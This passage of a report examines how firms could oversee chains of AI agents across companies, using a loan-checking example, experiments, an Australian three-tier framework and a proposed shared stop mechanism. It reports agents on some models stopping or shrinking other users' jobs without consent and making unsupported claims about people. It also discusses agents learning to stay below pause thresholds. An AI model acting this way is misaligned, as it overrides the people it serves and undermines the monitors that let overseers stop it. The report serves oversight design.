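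| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, unable to exchange messages | 7% | 2% |

With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a better total, so a firm that measured only the total would miss the interference.

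Messages did not always help, because agents often acted before they had read them. In a setting with shared food orders and travel bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but could see it in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. The agents honoured the request much more often when they could see it.

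A technical check on the shared platform helped more than giving one agent sole control of the checkout. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed and blocked the checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns with no changes. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Like CME's pause, the check delays an action until new information can arrive. It also needs a platform that all the agents use, and banks, income checkers and payslip readers don't share one.

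Mistakes can also pass between agents in such groups. In more than half of the runs in this setting with the two Claude models, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these claims caused the failures. They also used Opus 5, one of the two models, to judge which claims were unsupported, and did not check its judgments against human ones. In the loan chain, if C gave a pay period without support for it, the bank would receive what looked like an ordinary income figure.

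Agents can also fail together because they react alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that saw the same record of past results and could complete at most eight jobs between them. In one test, the researchers gave the agents no number, the same number or a different number each, to see whether a small difference in their instructions would make their choices more varied.

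| Number given to the agents | Average jobs completed, Sol | Average jobs completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same for all nine | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different for each | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The overall share of agents that chose the most popular option was nearly the same whether agents shared a number or received different ones. Different numbers helped because they varied the choices within each group. But a third model, Haiku, chose the same option whatever number it received, so whether the remedy works depends on the model.

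This matters for companies that rely on the same supplier. Suppose C's queue fills up and dozens of firms' agents, all running on D's model, look for another payslip reader. If they all choose company E at once, E's service may fail too, even though each agent chose reasonably. The experiments do not show how likely this is, because the agents worked in environments that researchers had built, without contracts between firms or staff who could intervene.

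### Where the comparison with markets fails

CME could pause E-Mini trading because every E-Mini trade went through its systems. The bank's request to B and B's request to C travel over separate connections, and no intermediary carries all the requests between the firms. Even the share exchanges, which had common rules and a regulator, agreed on which trades to cancel only after the market had closed.

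Markets also have a common clock, so investigators could place CME's pause at 2:45:28 and compare it with trading elsewhere. B and C each keep their own time, so if C's clock runs three seconds slow, its log may show C reading a payslip before B sent it. A shared identifier would still link the two records, but in a fast cascade an investigator would struggle to tell which agent acted first.

An exchange also has an obvious quantity to limit, which is price. A share that falls from $40 to one cent is clearly mispriced, while an incorrect monthly income of 1,200 euros can look normal. Exchanges can cancel a trade for both sides at once because they hold the record of it, but nobody can undo a loan refusal for an applicant who has already borrowed elsewhere.

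In other ways, the loan chain is easier to control than a market. A share price can change completely in six seconds, but few applicants need a refusal that fast. The bank could send approvals immediately and hold refusals until the next working day. If someone discovered the fault before then, the lending officer could correct the day's 240 affected decisions before any applicant heard of a refusal. Applicants who do not qualify would wait a day for bad news, which seems a minor drawback. Many other tasks that companies delegate to agents, such as ordering supplies or booking freight for next week, allow a similar delay, so the firm can run them slowly enough for its staff to intervene.

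### False halts and halts that spread

Where a delay is impractical, an automatic limit can replace the first two human delays, but it has to measure something useful. Suppose the bank normally refuses one applicant in five, or 120 of the 600 who apply each hour, and the misread payslips raise this to about 144. A limit that pauses the loan agent at 140 refusals an hour would trigger in about two-thirds of the hours with the fault. It would also pause a healthy agent about once a week by chance, and staff who have to restart it that often may stop checking why it paused. A higher limit would cause fewer false halts but miss the fault more often.

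A check on each application would work better. If applicants state their monthly income on the form, the bank's software could compare it with the income B reports and set the application aside when the two differ by more than half. A person would then review the applicant who earns 2,600 euros a month but whose income B reports as 1,200, while the agent continued with everyone else. Some applicants will overstate their income or confuse weekly and monthly pay, so staff would also have to review a few cases in which B's figure is correct.

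A mistaken halt does more harm when it stops more work. If B serves ten banks of bank A's size, stopping C's agent completely would hold up 6,000 checks an hour, while rejecting only the faulty format would affect 300. The Flash Crash also shows why firms should consider what others will do. If one bank plans to switch to a second supplier, the other nine may be planning the same switch.

A model supplier's halt can also spread. OpenAI has begun to stop some of its customers' requests automatically. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the customer's application receives an error and must then stop taking actions. Some types of request can only trigger an alert, and the system does not cover others.

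If D offered such a service, B or C would receive its stop as an error, and what happened next would depend on how those companies wrote their software. B's agent might report the income check as failed, try another supplier, or return an income of zero. If the loan agent accepted the zero, D's safety halt would cause another wrong refusal. The bank can test for this beforehand by asking B to send it a few deliberate errors and watching how its own agent handles them.

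## Shared rules between companies: the Australian framework and other proposals

Bank A's contract with B lets it ask B to make a few deliberate errors as a test. The bank can't arrange the same test with C or D, and no agreement commits all four companies to warn each other of a fault or to stop together. Reid and colleagues set out what such shared rules could contain in their August 2026 study for Australia's industry department. The study was the first publication of Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*.

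### Three tiers

The study sorts deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | It knows where each agent comes from | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations, under agreed rules | The shared framework vouches for its members | Each member for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them |
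| Open | No common authority | Only what an organisation can verify | Each organisation for its own agents; anything more needs collective action |

Reid and colleagues' main claim is that the tier determines which controls are available and who can use them. If bank A ran all three loan agents, it could switch off the payslip reader directly. Under agreed rules, it could require C to stop. In an open environment, it could only stop dealing with C.

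The tier depends on what a firm decides, not on how capable its agents are. The same purchasing agent moves from the first tier to the third if its owner lets it buy from unknown sellers on the open web. In the middle tier, members can write the rules together, or one company, such as a marketplace, can set them for everyone. The study compares this tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow common rules.

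The loan chain only partly fits the middle tier, because no rules bind the bank and C to each other. The four companies could sign one agreement, or B could pass the bank's terms on to its suppliers, as DORA requires for critical financial services.

### What the middle tier needs

The table groups the study's main proposals for this tier by who has to supply them.

| Purpose | Each firm | The agreement | Shared infrastructure |
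|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct events | Signs the records of its own agents' actions | Common definitions of important terms | A common identity system and a log that reveals tampering |
| Learn of faults | Monitors its own agents | A duty to report incidents to the other members | A channel for warnings |
| Test the whole chain | Enters its agents in joint tests | A duty to take part | A test environment with shared results |
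| Notice patterns across firms | Supplies monitoring data | A duty to share it | Monitoring of all members' agents together |
| Prevent or undo bad deals | Has a person approve large commitments | A dispute procedure and cancellation rights | A clearance period before a deal takes effect |
| Stop harmful activity | Limits its own agents | Common usage limits | Automatic slowing or pausing |

C's signature on a log segment would show that C had vouched for the record, but not that its agent had read the payslip correctly. Common definitions prevent the errors that arise when two firms' agents use the same field name, such as "deadline" or "authorised", to mean different things. A loan agreement could define "monthly income" as pay before tax and require C's agent to state the pay period, but the agent could still enter "month" for a payslip that covers two weeks.

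A joint test could catch that error. The members could send payslips with known incomes through all three agents and compare the results. They would have to repeat the test whenever C or D changed something, because C's agent used to read this format correctly. If partners won't take part, Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm simulate its partners' agents, but they consider this less reliable because the firm has to guess how the real ones work.

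Firms that pool their monitoring results can detect a fault that any one of them might mistake for chance. Suppose each of B's ten client banks checks 48 payslips a day, and a fault raises the share of wrong incomes from 1% to 5%. A bank that raises an alarm at three or more errors in a day would detect the fault on only 43% of days, and would have a false alarm about once in 80 days. If the banks pooled their 480 checks and set the threshold at 12 errors, they would detect the fault on more than 99% of days, with a false alarm about once in 260 days. They would need to share only their daily error counts, not the payslips.

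The study synthesises existing research and interviews with industry, and it does not test its controls. It says each control "could in principle" address a failure, and leaves the choice to the firms. Much of its evidence about failures comes from simulations, and some of its remedies come from financial markets. The simulation of eight organisations with a common monitor tested part of the idea, but not clearance periods or joint testing between real companies.

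### A purchase above the limit

Reid and colleagues illustrate the middle tier with a company that needs server hardware. A manager authorises the company's purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, and the agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. Server maintenance stretches the negotiation over a few days. In that time, the manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and agrees to a price above $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

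Suppose the price is $16,000. The controls would have had different effects.

| Control | Who supplies it | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Check the limit again before committing | The buyer | The agent finds the new limit and does not place the order |
| Have a person approve large purchases | The buyer | The manager refuses, if the threshold for approval is below $16,000 |
| Have both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format | The marketplace | The manager can object, if the confirmation reaches her before the deal closes |
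| Clearance period | The marketplace | The manager can cancel before the deal takes effect |
| Signed records | Both firms | The order stands, but the buyer can prove that it lowered the limit first |
| Automatic pause | The marketplace | None, because a single purchase looks normal |

A second check of the limit is the easiest remedy, and the buyer can add it without anyone's help. That check would not help if the manager noticed her mistake an hour after the deal, but a clearance period still would, provided that somebody looked at the order in time.

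It burdens the seller, which has to reserve the hardware while waiting. If the price fell overnight, a buyer could also cancel and reorder at the lower price. The marketplace could prevent this by charging a cancellation fee unless the agent had exceeded its authority.

Human approval is less dependable when an agent makes many purchases. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who receive too many requests get used to clicking "allow" without thinking. A manager will probably read three large orders a week before approving them, but probably not 200 a day.

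### What remains in an open environment

If the seller were an unknown company on the open web, no marketplace could hold the order or settle the dispute. Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker, and they describe two opposite ways to do so.

A firm can restrict its agent to a narrow job, with few tools and fixed procedures, so that a hostile partner can do little with it. This suits work such as extracting data from claims forms. The firm can instead run a more capable agent that follows voluntary standards and looks for partners that do the same, but this approach depends on shared services that hardly exist yet.

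The most important missing service is a widely trusted issuer of agent identities. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, began issuing the certificates that secure their connections. Withdrawing an agent's identity is also difficult, because without a central provider nobody can reliably notify everyone who might accept it.

Reputation scores can't substitute for shared rules while agent identities are easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A company with 50 agent identities could use them to recommend its own payslip-reading agent.

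A firm still controls what it sends and when it stops. Suppose B wants to try company E, which it found through a public directory. B could first send ten invented payslips with known incomes, then real ones with the names removed, and stop at the first error. But B could not make E delete a payslip, and there would be no authority over both companies that B could complain to.

### Singapore's and NIST's work

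Singapore launched a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The framework also addresses firms that use other companies' agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, those firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Bank A therefore could not use the framework to shift responsibility to B.

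The May update adds detail on several agents working together. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports new guidance on managing agents' identities and on monitoring agents that interact with external tools and services. The update also includes case studies on third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Reid and colleagues cite the original version for two controls between firms. The firms label data with its origin as it passes from agent to agent, and they jointly map which data crosses company boundaries. Such guidance can help bank A decide what to ask of B, but it can't oblige C to answer.

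NIST concentrates on technical standards. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises support for industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. One aim is for agents to work together across different systems. This would make chains like the bank's easier to build, whether or not anyone could stop them.

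A related NIST project is narrower. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how firms should revoke an agent's credentials, prove delegated authority and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The first phase covers only uses within enterprises, where firms have more control, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The project could address the purchasing agent that missed its new limit, since that fault lay inside the buyer's own systems, but it would probably not cover C's agent.

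The project is also at an early stage. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre that runs the project, still invited comments and listed a draft project description as future work. (The page writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper wrote "AI".)

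In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) argued that many of the risks come from how organisations decide whom to trust, rather than from weak encryption. It criticised improvised lists of approved partners, keys that staff register by hand and poor methods for revoking access, and said these don't scale to many parties. This supports the Australian study's emphasis on shared infrastructure, though the foundation would benefit from wider use of its own standards.

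### A shared stop mechanism

For the middle tier, Reid and colleagues propose that the shared infrastructure respond to dangerous activity by first slowing agents down and then pausing the whole system. They find that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across separate platforms, and that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint response. They leave open who would run such a mechanism, but the loan example suggests one possible design.

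The ten banks, B, C and D could appoint an independent operator that publishes a signed status of "run", "slow" or "stop" for each service. Every agent would have to read the status at least once a minute. If C's status changed to "stop", B's agent would send C nothing more, and the banks' agents would set aside applications without a verified income. Income checks would not have to pass through the operator's servers, so the operator would never see a payslip. B could act as the operator itself, but it might hesitate to stop a service because it would lose revenue with every halt. A body that all the members own, with staff on duty whenever the agents work, seems a better choice.

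**Who can trigger it.** C's engineer should be able to stop C's service immediately, since C has little to gain from a false alarm. If a bank wants to stop C for everyone, someone at the operator should have to confirm the request. An automatic limit, such as the 12 errors a day in the pooled checks, could slow the service and alert that person. Every stop should expire after 30 minutes unless a person renews it.

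**Who pays for a wrongful halt.** The ten banks receive 6,000 applications an hour, so a 30-minute halt delays 3,000. Suppose one applicant in 100 goes elsewhere as a result, and each costs a bank €200 in lost profit. The halt then costs €6,000. If the fault is real, 150 of those applications contain a misread payslip. About 120 of the applicants would be wrongly refused, since one in five would have been refused anyway. If each then pays €500 more for a loan elsewhere, the harm is €60,000. With p as the probability that the fault is real, a halt is worthwhile if

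p × €60,000 > €6,000,

or whenever p is above 10%. A sensible rule therefore has to accept many false halts. If C had to pay €6,000 for each one, its engineer would wait for more certainty while applicants bore the harm. It would be better for each member to bear its own losses from a halt that someone ordered in good faith, and for a member that lied to pay for the damage. The members can agree on this by contract, but the contract would not bind an applicant who lost a house because of the delay. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after a halt across platforms.

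Competition law could be an obstacle. Ten rival banks that jointly stop using a supplier might appear to be boycotting it, and a badly designed rule could harm customers. If sellers agreed to pause whenever prices fell, they could keep prices high. Pricing software can have a similar effect without any agreement. The Australian study cites research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted such software. The operator could reduce the risk by measuring only errors, keeping each bank's figures confidential and asking the competition authorities for advice in advance. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial suggests that limited sharing is practical, but it doesn't show that a joint halt would be lawful.

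A central operator could also become a single point of failure, which raises the same dilemma as live token checks. If agents stop whenever the status service is down, an outage halts all ten banks, but if they carry on, an attacker can keep them running by blocking the stop signal. The banks could run several copies of the service and agree that during an outage their agents will still approve loans but hold back refusals. Each bank would also keep its own stop button.

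A rival of B could abuse the mechanism by reporting invented errors, and an attacker with many false identities could do so on a larger scale. Verified membership, a second person's confirmation and automatic expiry would limit the damage. Reid and colleagues want the conditions for automatic pauses kept secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But members need to know what to prepare for. After the Flash Crash, uncertainty about cancelled trades made firms less willing to trade. The operator could publish what it measures and how members must respond, and disclose the exact thresholds only to an auditor.

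The hardest problem may be persuading firms to join. A halt costs the banks money, while most of the benefit goes to applicants. A bank outside the agreement could keep lending during the halt and attract the members' customers. Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail in a similar situation, where firms whose agents limit their use of a shared resource lose out to firms whose agents don't. Financial supervisors could require every bank to take part. In other industries, a marketplace or a large customer could make membership a condition of doing business.

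The study argues for building shared infrastructure early, because it may be expensive or impossible to add once many agents depend on other arrangements. But few companies' agents work together yet, so nobody knows which thresholds would be right. The members could begin with a list of people who always answer the phone, a common definition of "stop" and regular joint tests. They could then run the automatic limit for several months without letting it stop anything, and compare the times it would have stopped something with the faults they found.
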